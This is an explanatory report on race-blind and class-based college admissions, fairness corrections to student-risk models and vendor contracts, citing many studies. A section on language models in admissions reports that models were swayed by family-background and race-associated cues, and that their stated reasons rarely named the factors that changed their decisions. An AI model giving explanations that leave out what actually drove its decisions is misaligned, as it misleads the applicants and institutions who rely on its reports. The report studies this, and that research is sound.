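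| Average SAT score of the college's students | Share of all enrolment | Change in Black share of admitted students | Change in Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 or more | 3% | −38% | −27% |
| 1300–1399 | 7% | −25% | −13% |
| 1200–1299 | 12% | −6% | −5% |
| Below 1200 | 78% | Little change | Little change |

These are relative changes, so a Black share of 10% in the top tier would fall to about 6%. The average SAT score of admitted students rises by 10 points in that tier and by less than 5 elsewhere. Colleges that admit most of their applicants had little need for a racial preference, so removing race from their decisions changes little.

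Sirolly and colleagues also simulated making test scores optional at every college. In the top tier, this raised the Black share by only 4% and the Hispanic share by 6%. When colleges also stopped considering race, the Black share still fell by 34% and the Hispanic share by 21%.

Their estimates for race include preferences for correlated traits missing from the profiles, such as family income, so they may overstate the effect of removing race alone. The data also overrepresent successful applications. Applicants reported getting into 23% of the top-tier colleges they applied to, while the true admission rate was 13%. Still, the broad pattern matches earlier studies. Sirolly and colleagues cite an analysis of Harvard's own records by Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, who estimated that ending racial preferences there would reduce the Black share of admitted students by 72% and the Hispanic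 share by 51%. The top-tier figures are averages, and the effect at a single college can be much larger.

### Enrolment after 2023

The first students to apply after the Supreme Court's ruling started college in autumn 2024. Sirolly and colleagues collected the early figures, which varied widely even among similar colleges. At MIT, the Black share of new students fell from 15% to 5% in a year and the Hispanic share from 16% to 11%, while the Asian share rose from 40% to 47%. At Yale, the Black share stayed at 13% and the Hispanic share rose from 18% to 19%, while the Asian share fell from 30% to 24%. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had smaller declines than MIT, and Duke had no substantial change.

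Simulations that hold everything else constant can't explain that variety. A large change in who applied is unlikely to explain it overall, because national application data for 2023–24 showed no marked break from earlier trends. Colleges did change their practices. Duke visited more high schools to publicise a new tuition grant, and the share of Yale's new students with federal Pell grants, which go to low-income students, rose from 22% to 25%. MIT also expanded its recruitment and financial aid, but the Black share of its class still fell by two-thirds, so such efforts did not guarantee a stable class.

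A single year's figures can also mislead. Colleges count race differently, and enrolment figures leave out admitted students who declined their offers. Few selective colleges use a formula to admit students, so these changes are evidence about the ban on considering race and only indirectly about admissions models.

### The case for a blind ranking

The claim that removing race does not improve academic merit depends on how researchers measure merit. Lee and colleagues used test percentiles, which have little room to rise above 97, and the university's decisions, which had taken race into account. Neither measures how students perform once they enrol. At an engineering-focused university, a combined test score could also hide differences in mathematics. MIT concluded from its own research that test scores, especially in mathematics, significantly improve its predictions of academic success.

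An average over the whole group also understates the difference between the applicants who leave it and those who replace them. The underrepresented minority share fell by 33 percentage points, so at least a third of the top fifth changed. If everyone had submitted a score, an average gain of 10 SAT points would mean the newcomers scored up to about 30 points higher than the people they replaced. That gap is still modest, and it is unknown whether it would affect grades or graduation at that university.

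Many opponents of race-conscious admissions would object to it even if the gap were zero. They hold that each applicant has a right to be assessed without regard to race, and that the composition of the class can't show whether the college respected that right. On this view, neither the fall from 53% to 20% nor a rise would show whether the blind ranking is fair. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the related concern that a developer who uses race to prevent bias against Black people may be discriminating against white people. Some minority applicants also gain from a blind ranking. In the top tier of colleges that Sirolly and colleagues simulated, the South Asian share of admitted students rose by 19%, compared with 8% for white students and 9% for East Asian students.

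Kleinberg and colleagues note the disagreement over whether affirmative action is compatible with nondiscrimination, and they do not claim an algorithm can settle it. A model can estimate how much lower average grades would be in a more diverse class, if at all, but the college still has to decide whether the added diversity justifies any drop.

Equal treatment is harder to define when the same evidence means different things in different groups. If recommendation letters are biased in the way Kleinberg and colleagues describe, a college that gives every letter the same weight treats students unequally. That is a good argument for using race to correct a biased measure, but it does not justify the much larger preference that Lee and colleagues' model learned from past decisions.

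## Can household income and parental education stand in for race?

A college that cannot consider race can still favour applicants from poorer families or those whose parents have no degree. In the United States, Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than white applicants to fit both descriptions, so reformers have long proposed replacing racial preferences with class preferences. But highly selective institutions appear to admit far fewer Black students under class preferences than under racial ones. Household income and parental education are also hard to define and often missing from a university's records, which limits their usefulness in any model.

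### Who counts as first-in-family

Common App, which runs an application system shared by many US colleges, tested how much the definition of first-generation status matters. *First-generation status in context, part two* (Kim, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) applied eight definitions to the same 1.19 million domestic applicants from the 2022 season. Six of the definitions are below.

| An applicant is first-in-family if… | Applicants who qualify | Difference from the federal definition |
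|---|---|---|
| neither parent attended college | 304,338 | −31% |
| neither parent has even a two-year degree | 377,354 | −15% |
| neither parent has a bachelor's degree (the US federal definition) | 442,932 | – |
| no adult caregiver at home has a US bachelor's degree | 519,659 | +17% |
| no adult caregiver at home had a US bachelor's degree before the applicant was born | 606,001 | +37% |
| the applicant does not have two parents with bachelor's degrees | 709,850 | +60% |

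First-in-family applicants make up between a quarter and three-fifths of all applicants, depending on the definition. Ignoring parents' foreign degrees is enough to add about 60,000 people to the group. Georgetown University notes that some colleges count students as first-in-family if their parents earned a four-year degree in another country. Such a parent may know little about US admissions but still earn a professional salary.

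Kim and colleagues argue that the right definition depends on what it is used for. A programme that helps with application deadlines might ask whether any adult at home attended a US college. One that helps graduates find jobs might give more weight to whether the parents had degrees, from any country, while the student was growing up.

The definition of first-generation status also changes how closely the feature tracks income and race. Depending on the definition, between 48% and 66% of first-generation applicants qualify for a fee waiver, Common App's proxy for low income, and between 45% and 58% are from underrepresented minorities. A weight fitted under one definition may therefore be wrong under another. Even under a single definition, there can be large differences among applicants with the same yes-or-no value. *First-generation status in context, part three* (Kim, Armstrong and colleagues,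 2024) reports an average high school GPA of 3.62 for applicants whose parents both had two-year degrees, compared with 3.37 for those with a single listed parent who had not attended college.

Income and parental education also identify different groups of applicants. Under the federal definition, about 60% of first-in-family applicants qualify for a fee waiver, compared with 15% of other applicants. Roughly 110,000 low-income applicants have a parent with a degree. Income usually means one year's earnings, without savings or property. The average income of a neighbourhood is a cruder substitute, because under every definition tested, fewer than half of first-in-family applicants lived in a zip code with below-median income.

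### What missing answers do to a model

Students usually report their parents' education themselves, and some do not know it. In the 2022 season, 12% of Common App applicants had limited information about at least one parent. If a college favours first-in-family applicants, students also have a reason to understate their parents' education, and the college cannot easily check it.

The gaps in universities' own records can be much larger. The Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied had first-in-family status for only 47% of students. Its data on how students paid for their studies showed little more than whether they were domestic or international. The researchers kept both features in their model because the college's system used them, but left them out of their fairness checks because the data were too poor. Both could therefore affect a student's score, but no one could measure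 whether the scores were fair to first-in-family students. In *Missing Data on Physics Exams*, Paul, Webb and Chessey (2026) had first-in-family status for 62% of the 20,281 students in one US university's physics courses, but race for 94%.

The effect of missing answers on a model depends on how the software treats them. Suppose a college has 1,000 students. Of the 400 who are first-in-family, 30% leave, compared with 20% of the other 600. The college knows whether students are first-in-family for only 47% of each group, so it can identify 188 of the 400.

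If the software treats a blank as "no", it groups the remaining 212 first-in-family students with the 600 others. About 22.6% of this mixed group leave, so the gap in the model's data shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.4. If the software instead treats "unknown" as a third category, everyone in that category gets a predicted risk of 24%, the average for the whole college, which is too low for the first-in-family students and too high for the rest.

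Missing answers can also help predict who leaves. If the college asks about parents' education at an orientation event, a blank partly identifies students who did not attend, and they may be more likely to leave for reasons unrelated to their parents' education. Tree-based software such as XGBoost can use this pattern because it can send every student with a missing value down whichever branch best fits past outcomes. The feature labeled as parental education then partly measures contact with the college.

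Staff may not notice any of this. In *This is not a data problem* (2024), a study of Centennial College in Ontario, a staff member explained that the college's modelling platform handles missing values automatically. McConvey, Das and colleagues later rebuilt the college's early warning system for *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* (2026), but they had no data on race or disability, so they could not test whether first-in-family status or funding source was standing in for either.

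### A simulation of class-based law school admissions

Class can replace race in admissions only if class-based preferences favour largely the same people as race-based ones. Xiang and Rubin (2015), in *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System*, tested this with data on students who entered US law schools in 1991. Law schools suit this test because they rely heavily on two numbers, undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT admission test.

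The researchers scored each student's family background from the parents' education and occupations and from how the student ranked the family's income. They labelled the lowest-scoring 1,510 students "low-status", to match the number of Black students in the data. Only 251 students were in both groups. A preference for the low-status group would therefore miss 83% of Black students, and 83% of the people it helped would be white. (The study left out other racial groups.)

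Xiang and Rubin then estimated the chances that Black and white students with given grades and LSAT scores would attend law schools in each of five tiers of selectivity. A Black student with an LSAT score of 40, on the scale then in use, had about a 35% chance of attending a top-tier school, compared with 10% for a white student. The simulation gave low-status students of any race the actual chances of Black students, and gave everyone else the chances of white students. The number of places for the favoured group in each tier stayed the same.

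| | Racial preference (actual) | Class preference (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Black students in the top tier | 147 | 29 |
| Black students in the second tier | 278 | 141 |
| Low-status students in the top tier | 87 | 147 |
| Low-status students in the second tier | 270 | 278 |

The number of Black students in the top tier fell by 80%, partly because of the small overlap and partly because of test scores. Low-status white students typically had higher LSAT scores than Black students from better-off families, so they took most of the places that the class preference opened up. Low-status Black students still had an advantage, but they now had to compete with low-status white students who had it too.

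The data are more than thirty years old, and 14,291 students had at least one gap in their family information. The researchers filled these gaps with assumptions, such as giving one parent the other's education level. A preference that reached beyond the poorest 1,510 students would include more Black students, but also many more white students. These weaknesses make the exact numbers uncertain but are unlikely to account for a drop from 147 to 29.

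### Why income predicts race poorly among high scorers

California banned racial preferences in admissions at its public universities, starting with the undergraduates who entered in 1998. According to a literature review by the University of California, the economist Zachary Bleemer estimated that these preferences had raised underrepresented minority enrolment by 12% across the university, but by more than 60% at Berkeley and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Any replacement for the preferences therefore had to make up the largest loss at these two campuses, the most selective in the university.

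Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, analysed UCLA applications from before and after a 2006 reform. The table below shows the racial make-up of applicants in 2004–6, by SAT mathematics score and family income. The first income column in each half also includes applicants who did not report an income.

| SAT mathematics score | Black: $100,000 or more | Black: $40,000–99,000 | Black: under $40,000 | Hispanic or Native American: $100,000 or more | Hispanic or Native American: $40,000–99,000 | Hispanic or Native American: under $40,000 |
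|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700–720 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 640–660 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| 580–600 | 3.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 11.4% | 19.9% | 26.6% |
| All scores | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 18.1% | 30.0% |

Across all applicants, those with low incomes were about twice as likely to be Black as those with high incomes. But among applicants with the same mathematics score, income had almost no relationship with being Black. Income better predicted whether an applicant was Hispanic or Native American, but only at lower scores. A university that chooses mainly among high scorers would therefore gain little racial diversity from an income preference.

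### What UCLA changed in 2006

By 2006, UCLA was facing protests over how few Black students it enrolled. Until then, its application readers had scored applicants' academic records separately from their "life challenges", but a new process asked them for a single overall judgment. Over the next three years, the underrepresented minority share of admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points, and the Black share rose from 2.3% to 3.7%.

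Zitzewitz estimated how each trait affected the odds of admission and found that UCLA's preference for disadvantaged families weakened after the reform, so this was not a switch from race to class. Before the reform, an applicant whose parents' education was one standard deviation above average had 46% lower odds of admission than an otherwise similar applicant whose parents had average education. Afterwards the difference was 15%. The same difference for family income fell from 31% to 15%. Test scores also counted for less, while grades counted for more.

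Disadvantaged applicants with high scores lost the most. Their admission rate fell from 76% to 67%, and it fell in every racial group. Among Black applicants in this group, the rate fell from 74% to 53%, although there were only 65 of them before the reform and 77 after it. Applicants with lower scores and well-educated parents did slightly better than before.

Zitzewitz's explanation is that the university faced two constraints at once. It wanted more minority students, but a court could check whether race affected its decisions after accounting for applicants' other traits. If race has no effect of its own, the following must hold:

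number of minority students admitted = sum of each admitted student's predicted probability of being from a minority

The prediction uses only the traits the court takes into account, such as scores, grades and family background. If a college admits 1,000 people whose predicted probability of being Black averages 2%, it can admit 20 Black students. To admit 37, it has to choose a class whose average probability is 3.7%, which means favouring applicants of every race whose records resemble those of Black applicants. At UCLA, those records combined lower test scores and weaker schools with low to middling family income and parental education. A poor applicant with a very high score did not fit that profile.

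UCLA did not follow this rule strictly. After accounting for the other traits in the data, being Black multiplied the odds of admission by about 2.4 before the reform and 4.7 after it. Some of this difference in odds may reflect information that admissions readers saw but the data omitted, including which high school applicants attended, their advanced courses and whether they had a single parent.

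Zitzewitz built an index of the qualities that UCLA's decisions had rewarded before 2006, including test scores, grades and a disadvantaged background. Under the reform, the average for admitted students fell by 0.21. That is 4 to 5 times the 0.04 decline that would have occurred if the university had reached the same racial mix by simply moving places from one group to another. When only scores and grades are counted, Zitzewitz's figures imply that the decline under the reform was about twice as large as the decline from moving places. Neither comparison measures how the admitted students went on to perform.

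Under a strict ban on considering race, raising Black enrolment would lower average test scores more than a direct racial preference would. Zitzewitz simulated a UCLA that ignored race but favoured applicants whose other traits made them more likely to be Black, until Black students reached 3.7% of the class. The average SAT score fell from 2011 to 1867, out of 2400. With a direct racial preference, it fell only to 2003. The drop in the full index was about 16 times as large under the race-blind method, or 9 times if UCLA had no existing preference for disadvantaged applicants. The race-blind method also raised the Hispanic and Native American share to 26%, compared with 15% under the racial preference, because many more applicants from those groups had the favoured traits.

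Better stand-ins for race would reduce the loss from race-blind admissions. *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006) modelled colleges that could use almost everything they knew about an applicant except race. It found that the extra loss from being race-blind was about as large as the loss from ignoring test scores. Zitzewitz puts their ratio at about 3 and attributes the difference to zip codes, whose racial make-up accounted for most of their model's predictive power. A court might well refuse to treat such a close proxy as race-neutral. According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), US colleges may still recruit based on race-neutral traits that correlate with race, but the law is less settled on preferences adopted for their racial effect.

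### Widening access by class and restoring racial diversity

A college might favour poorer applicants because it wants to admit more of them, whatever their race. The preference achieves that almost by definition, so the main question is whether the students succeed. In Xiang and Rubin's simulation, the share of low-status students who passed the bar exam at the first attempt fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.7%, although more of them attended top schools. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, students from disadvantaged high schools earned almost the same first-year grades as others with the same test scores.

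The evidence is much less encouraging when the aim is to restore racial diversity. A research synthesis from the UCLA Civil Rights Project finds that alternatives to affirmative action do not make up for its loss. Restoring racial diversity can also conflict with helping disadvantaged applicants. At UCLA, disadvantaged high scorers lost places while the Black share of the class rose.

Recent enrolment figures show that success in recruiting low-income students does not always raise a college's share of Black students. Fortune (2025) reports that Swarthmore, a small selective college in Pennsylvania, enrolled more low-income students than it expected after it began offering scholarships earlier and cutting students' everyday costs. In the same year, the Black share of its new students fell from 8% to 5%. Its admissions dean pointed out that not all minority students are low-income. Yale enrolled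 more low-income students while its Black share held steady, but the totals do not show whether enrolling more low-income students helped keep that share steady.

Class preferences may do more for racial diversity at colleges that admit students with a wider range of scores, because income is more closely related to race there. But those colleges have less need of a substitute for racial preferences, since most of them gave little weight to race.

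### How language models weigh family background

Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the colleges turning to AI to help review applications. A language model's output can favor applicants from some family backgrounds over others, even if nobody at the college chose that.

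*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, published in 2025, tested this with 30,000 invented applicants. The researchers gave each one a family income, then generated grades, test scores, activities and four signs of social background to match patterns in Common App data. They asked four small open models released in 2024 (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) to admit or reject the applicants at 60 real US colleges. The models gave only a decision in one version of the test and added a short explanation in the other. The two versions used about five million prompts in total.

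Moving up one fifth of the academic performance ranking multiplied the odds of admission by 2.5 to 3.8. When the prompt did not state the college's exact acceptance rate, qualifying for a fee waiver multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 5.9, depending on the model. For an applicant who otherwise had a 20% chance, that raises the chance to between 32% and 59%. First-in-family status had a similar effect. These figures exclude Llama, which rejected nearly everyone unless it was required to explain its decisions.

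The preference for disadvantaged applicants was strong even among top performers. When the prompt stated the acceptance rate of a highly selective college, Gemma admitted 27% of top performers from the most disadvantaged fifth of families, more than four times its rate for those from the most advantaged fifth. But the models slightly favoured applicants from richer zip codes and private schools, which are less direct signs of wealth. They seem to have responded more to labels that openly mark disadvantage than to the applicant's circumstances as a whole.

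Asking the models for an explanation changed many decisions, often from rejection to admission for disadvantaged applicants. The paper's abstract describes this as amplifying the preference for these applicants, but its regression results show that fee waivers and first-in-family status generally had weaker effects when the models gave explanations. First-in-family status appeared in 67% of the explanations and zip code in only 5%.

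The applicant profiles included neither race nor essays, so the experiment cannot show how such preferences would affect the racial composition of a class. All four models are far behind current ones, and few tests have examined how newer models treat income and parental education.

In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), five models chose between fictional researchers who were asking academics for help. Some models disadvantaged people from the Global South and others disadvantaged people from wealthier countries, so a preference for the less well-off may not carry over from one model to another.

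In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In the hiring test, names associated with Black candidates raised the acceptance rates of five models by about 3 to 4 percentage points, and the models rarely cited race. A college therefore can't rely on a model's explanations to learn how family background affects its decisions, and would have to compare those decisions on paired applications.

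## Can unequal errors be corrected after the model is built?

A university can change which students a finished model flags, but this usually shifts errors from one group to another without improving the predictions. Developers have more options earlier, when they prepare the training data or fit the model. At any stage, a correction has to favour one measure of fairness over another, because an imperfect model cannot meet all of them when base rates differ between groups.

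### Where developers can intervene

| Correction | What changes | Past students' attribute | Attribute of the student being scored | What the university must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How much each past record counts | Needed | Not needed | The training data |
| Fairness constraint | How the software fits the model | Needed | Usually not needed | The training process |
| Adjusting scores or thresholds | Who gets a flag | Needed to set the adjustment | Needed, or guessed from other features | The scores |

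*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications. Of these, 212 intervened during training, 123 changed the data beforehand and 56 adjusted the results afterwards, with some doing more than one. Most colleges that buy their software can only adjust the results, which is the approach researchers have studied least.

Reweighting gives each past student a weight:

weight = (group's share of all students × outcome's share of all students) / share of all students with both

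In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 students in group A leave, as do 50 of the 100 in group B. Each leaver in group A gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.15, or 1.33, and each leaver in group B gets 0.8. Stayers get 0.86 in group A and 1.2 in group B. In the weighted data, 40% of each group leaves, so a model fitted to those data is less likely to give students in group B a higher risk.

But students in group B do leave more often, so lowering their predicted risk can mean missing more of them. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated data. In one case, the base rate was 13.5% in a group containing a fifth of the people and 10% among everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more people in the higher-risk group. That group's missed-case rate rose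 by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

The simulations assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct. Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighting may partly repair the data if the records understate how often a group has the outcome. Colleges usually know who left, so this defence of reweighting is weaker for a model that predicts retention than for one that predicts grades, which biased instructors may have given.

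A fairness constraint works during fitting. The software looks for the weights that give the fewest errors, but rejects any that make the gap between groups larger than a chosen limit. The finished model can reduce the gap without using the attribute as a feature, by giving weight to permitted features that correlate with it.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed how a correction can go wrong in admissions, using records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one model without a constraint and one with a constraint meant to equalise admission rates. The constraint changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including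 five women whose other features, such as country and research interests, resembled those of male applicants. Some men gained places because their features resembled women's.

Separate thresholds for men and women would have avoided this. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of admission rates, the most accurate rule is to admit the highest-scoring applicants within each group, with scores from a model that uses group membership as an input. In their test, the unconstrained model admitted women at 71% of the rate for men. The constraint raised this to only 78%, while separate thresholds could raise it to nearly 100% and reduce accuracy by less than 1%.

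A model's results can be adjusted without retraining it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes corrections that use only a person's score and protected attribute at the time of the decision, though setting them up requires past outcomes for each group. When the attribute is unknown, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) instead uses the probability that the person belongs to each group, estimated from other features. If groups have separate thresholds, two students with the same score can get different decisions, which may be unlawful for some attributes and uses.

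### Four corrections on national data

Gándara and colleagues tested corrections on survey data from 15,244 US students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They fitted four common types of model with 27 features to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree, and about 77% of the predictions were correct. The error rates below come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
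|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who graduated | 73% | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 6% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% |

The second row matters most in admissions, and the third in a support programme. The model would flag 72% of the Hispanic students who did not graduate, but only 35% of the white students who did not. Its largest error was overestimating graduation rates for white and Asian students. It predicted that 84% of white students would graduate, when 72% did, while its prediction for Hispanic students, 61%, was close to the true figure.

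The researchers tested two corrections to the data and two that work during training. Reweighting made little difference to the random forest. A method that alters the other features until their distributions overlap between groups did better, especially for Black students. The most effective method added a fairness constraint during training, but even it did not close the gaps. These three methods lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%. The fourth, which also works during training, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. A constraint alone should not do that, so the corrected model probably differed from the uncorrected one in some other way.

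Gándara and Anahideh report that correction during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. Their article does not give the change in the opposite error, Hispanic students wrongly predicted to succeed. A model can reach 2% by predicting success for nearly everyone, and a college using it to decide whom to support would then miss many more of the Hispanic students who were going to fail.

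The methods also required the researchers to sort students into just two groups, so they put white and Asian students in one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the other. Narrowing the gap between the two groups can leave gaps within each, and the constraint helped Hispanic students more than Black students.

Gándara and colleagues chose not to test adjustments made after training, because these often perform worse and are more controversial. Such adjustments may still be the only option for a college that cannot retrain its model.

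### Six corrections to a model the college cannot open

McConvey and colleagues tested such adjustments on the records of 168,550 students who entered an Ontario college between 2008 and 2023. Because they could not experiment on the college's working system, they built a similar one with 46 features, including age, gender, funding source and first-in-family status. It predicted at entry whether a student would complete their programme in the time allowed. They then treated the model as unchangeable, set up each correction on one part of the data and tested it on 42,138 other students.

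They corrected for age, gender and residency separately, using six methods:

- *A single tuned threshold* moves the cutoff for everyone.
- *Separate recalibration* fits a new equation to the scores of each group.
- *The reject option* changes only predictions near the cutoff, in favour of a group labelled disadvantaged.
- *Bias scores* identify suspect predictions and reverse them.
- *Bias mitigation* uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student's attribute were different, then replaces some predictions.
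- *Equal flag rates* come from a different threshold for each group, set here to flag about half of each.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of students who did not complete and whom the model missed. The second is the percentage who completed but were flagged.

| Group | Before | Tuned threshold | Reject option | Bias scores | Bias mitigation | Equal flag rates |
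|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 43 / 6 | 49 / 4 | 36 / 10 | 43 / 6 | 43 / 6 | 12 / 37 |
| 25–35 | 62 / 2 | 67 / 1 | 56 / 4 | 62 / 2 | 62 / 2 | 13 / 42 |
| Over 35 | 67 / 3 | 71 / 2 | 63 / 5 | 67 / 3 | 67 / 3 | 16 / 44 |
| Women | 56 / 3 | 61 / 2 | 50 / 6 | 84 / <1 | 56 / 3 | 12 / 41 |
| Men | 41 / 7 | 45 / 5 | 34 / 11 | 73 / <1 | 41 / 7 | 12 / 37 |
| Domestic | 44 / 8 | 50 / 5 | 38 / 12 | 44 / 8 | 44 / 8 | 16 / 37 |
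| International | 56 / 2 | 56 / 2 | 58 / 2 | 55 / 2 | 77 / 1 | 9 / 50 |

Separate recalibration is not in the table because it changed only 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. The tuned threshold mostly shortened the adviser's list, so the college would miss more struggling students in nearly every group.

Before any correction, the model missed a larger share of struggling students among women, older students and international students. Students in these groups completed more often, so fewer of them scored low enough to be flagged. None of the methods narrowed these gaps substantially without a drawback that a college would find hard to accept.

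Equalizing flag rates came closest, identifying between 84% and 91% of struggling students in every group in the table, but only by flagging half the college. In McConvey and colleagues' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. However, the researchers chose the target of one half. The same method could flag about 18% of each group, keeping the list at its original length, but the study did not test this.

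With the bias-scores method, a very small group can determine the result for everyone. For gender, the method had to bring the gap in false alarms below 5 percentage points. Women and men already met that target, but the category "unknown gender", which combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing from the records, did not. It had 42 students in the test data, and the model had wrongly flagged about 6 of the 18 who completed. That category is probably why the method removed flags until almost no successful student had one. The method changed 4,842 predictions and cut the list of flagged students by about two-thirds. False alarms were then nearly equal across genders, but the college would have missed 84% of struggling women and 73% of struggling men.

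McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre". The figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

### Who moves on and off the list

When the researchers corrected for residency, the reject option and bias mitigation both favoured international students, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. The researchers' versions of both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, and there were fewer international students than domestic students, so the methods predicted success for even more international students.

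Changing a prediction in a student's favour can harm that student if they need help. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The published rates imply that about 575 of those students did not complete. The correction took them off the list of people an adviser would contact and raised the share of struggling international students the college would miss from 56% to 77%.

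The model normally flags anyone whose predicted chance of completing is below 0.5. The reject option changes this for students between 0.4 and 0.6, removing flags from those in the "disadvantaged" group and flagging everyone else. When international students are treated as the "disadvantaged" group, domestic students between 0.5 and 0.6 gain flags and international students between 0.4 and 0.5 lose them.

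The researchers also ran the correction the other way, counting domestic students as disadvantaged because the model predicted success for fewer of them. The published rates and group sizes imply roughly these movements:

| Group treated as disadvantaged | Added to the list | Taken off the list |
|---|---|---|
| International | 1,060 domestic students, of whom 450 did not complete | 80 international students, of whom 50 did not complete |
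| Domestic | 640 international students, of whom 280 did not complete | 940 domestic students, of whom 510 did not complete |

The second version cut the gap in flag rates from 16 percentage points to about 9. It also narrowed the gap in missed students, with the college missing 50% of struggling domestic students and 46% of struggling international students. But the domestic students it removed from the list had a 54% chance of not completing, while the international students it added had a 44% chance, so advisers would have passed over students at higher risk to see students at lower risk. The college would have missed about 230 more struggling students overall, partly because the list was about 300 names shorter.

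The first version reached about 400 more struggling students overall, but it needed a list nearly 1,000 names longer and widened the gap in flag rates to 21 points. Both versions only changed which students near the cutoff got a flag, without adding any information about who would struggle.

Bias mitigation still failed with the labels reversed, changing no predictions. The researchers had adapted it to work without access to the model, and their version could correct only in favour of a minority. Someone at the college therefore has to decide which group is disadvantaged, and in what sense, before running any such method. McConvey and colleagues warn that a group's low rate of predicted success is no more reliable a sign of disadvantage than its small size.

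The study's exact figures apply to one college and to a model that may differ from the vendor's. The study also had no data on race or disability. The general patterns are more likely to recur elsewhere, because they result from different completion rates, very small groups and a fixed number of advisers.

### What a university can ask of a vendor

Some colleges buy a finished product, such as EAB's Navigate360, while others buy a platform that builds a model from the college's data and chooses the method automatically. In both cases, the college usually controls the data it sends and how it uses the scores, but not how the model is fitted. Without that control, it can't use reweighting, fairness constraints, or Pope and Sydnor's method, which requires refitting the model with the attribute included.

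A contract can restore some of these options. The most basic requirement is each student's numerical score, because a college that receives only "low", "medium" or "high" cannot set its own threshold or check calibration properly. The college also needs to know which features the model uses and exactly what outcome it predicts. The Ontario college's definition of failure included students who transferred to another institution, and adjusting the scores cannot separate them from students who failed their courses.

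McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts require vendors to disclose the demographics of the training data and their reasons for choosing features. They also recommend regular audits shared with student representatives, penalties if gaps between groups exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when the college's circumstances change. The right to retraining would widen a college's options most, particularly if it let the college add new data and choose which outcome the model predicts. In Virginia, Bird and colleagues found less bias among students who already had a college record, which suggests that more data could help. Gándara and Anahideh suggest, more modestly, that colleges ask vendors for regular updates on how well the model performs.

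A contract that limits gaps in error rates between groups needs careful wording. If it had specified only equal false alarms, it would have favored the bias-scores correction, which left most struggling students off the list. A safer clause would set limits on false alarms, missed students and the length of the list, and require separate results for each group.

Colleges may struggle to get or use such terms. A few companies dominate the market, so a single college has little bargaining power, and many colleges lack staff who could judge a vendor's claims. McConvey and colleagues cite research in which audit rights proved worthless because the systems were too complex or the vendor did not cooperate. They also cite evidence that, where resources are scarce, hiring more advisers can help students more than improving the predictions.

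## Does being flagged help or harm a student?

A flag helps a student only if something useful follows it. The university may offer tutoring, money or a meeting with an adviser. But the adviser may suggest an easier subject, as critics of EAB's Major Explorer feared. Lecturers who know about the flag may expect less of the student, and a student who learns of the flag may feel unwelcome. A university that wants a better retention rate may encourage the student to leave. The best evidence is on offers of help, and most of it shows small effects or none.

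### Georgia State and the MAAPS trial

Georgia State University in Atlanta is the best-known success story. New America's *The Promise and Peril of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* describes its reputation for using predictions to help close gaps in achievement for first-in-family, low-income, Black and Latino students. A case study by the vendor EAB, *Improving Student Outcomes with Data-driven Advising and Institutional Transformation* (2019), reports that the university's six-year graduation rate rose from about 32% to 51% in ten years. The university was also redesigning its advising, so the rise alone can't show how much the predictions contributed. Renick (2023), the Georgia State official who led the work, asked "How do we show causation?" after presenting before-and-after figures.

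Renick's answer was a randomised trial called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), which ran at Georgia State and ten other large public universities. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluation, covers 10,037 low-income or first-in-family students who started in autumn 2016. About half received only their university's usual advising. The others also had a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who helped them plan their degree and contacted them when an alert suggested they were going off track.

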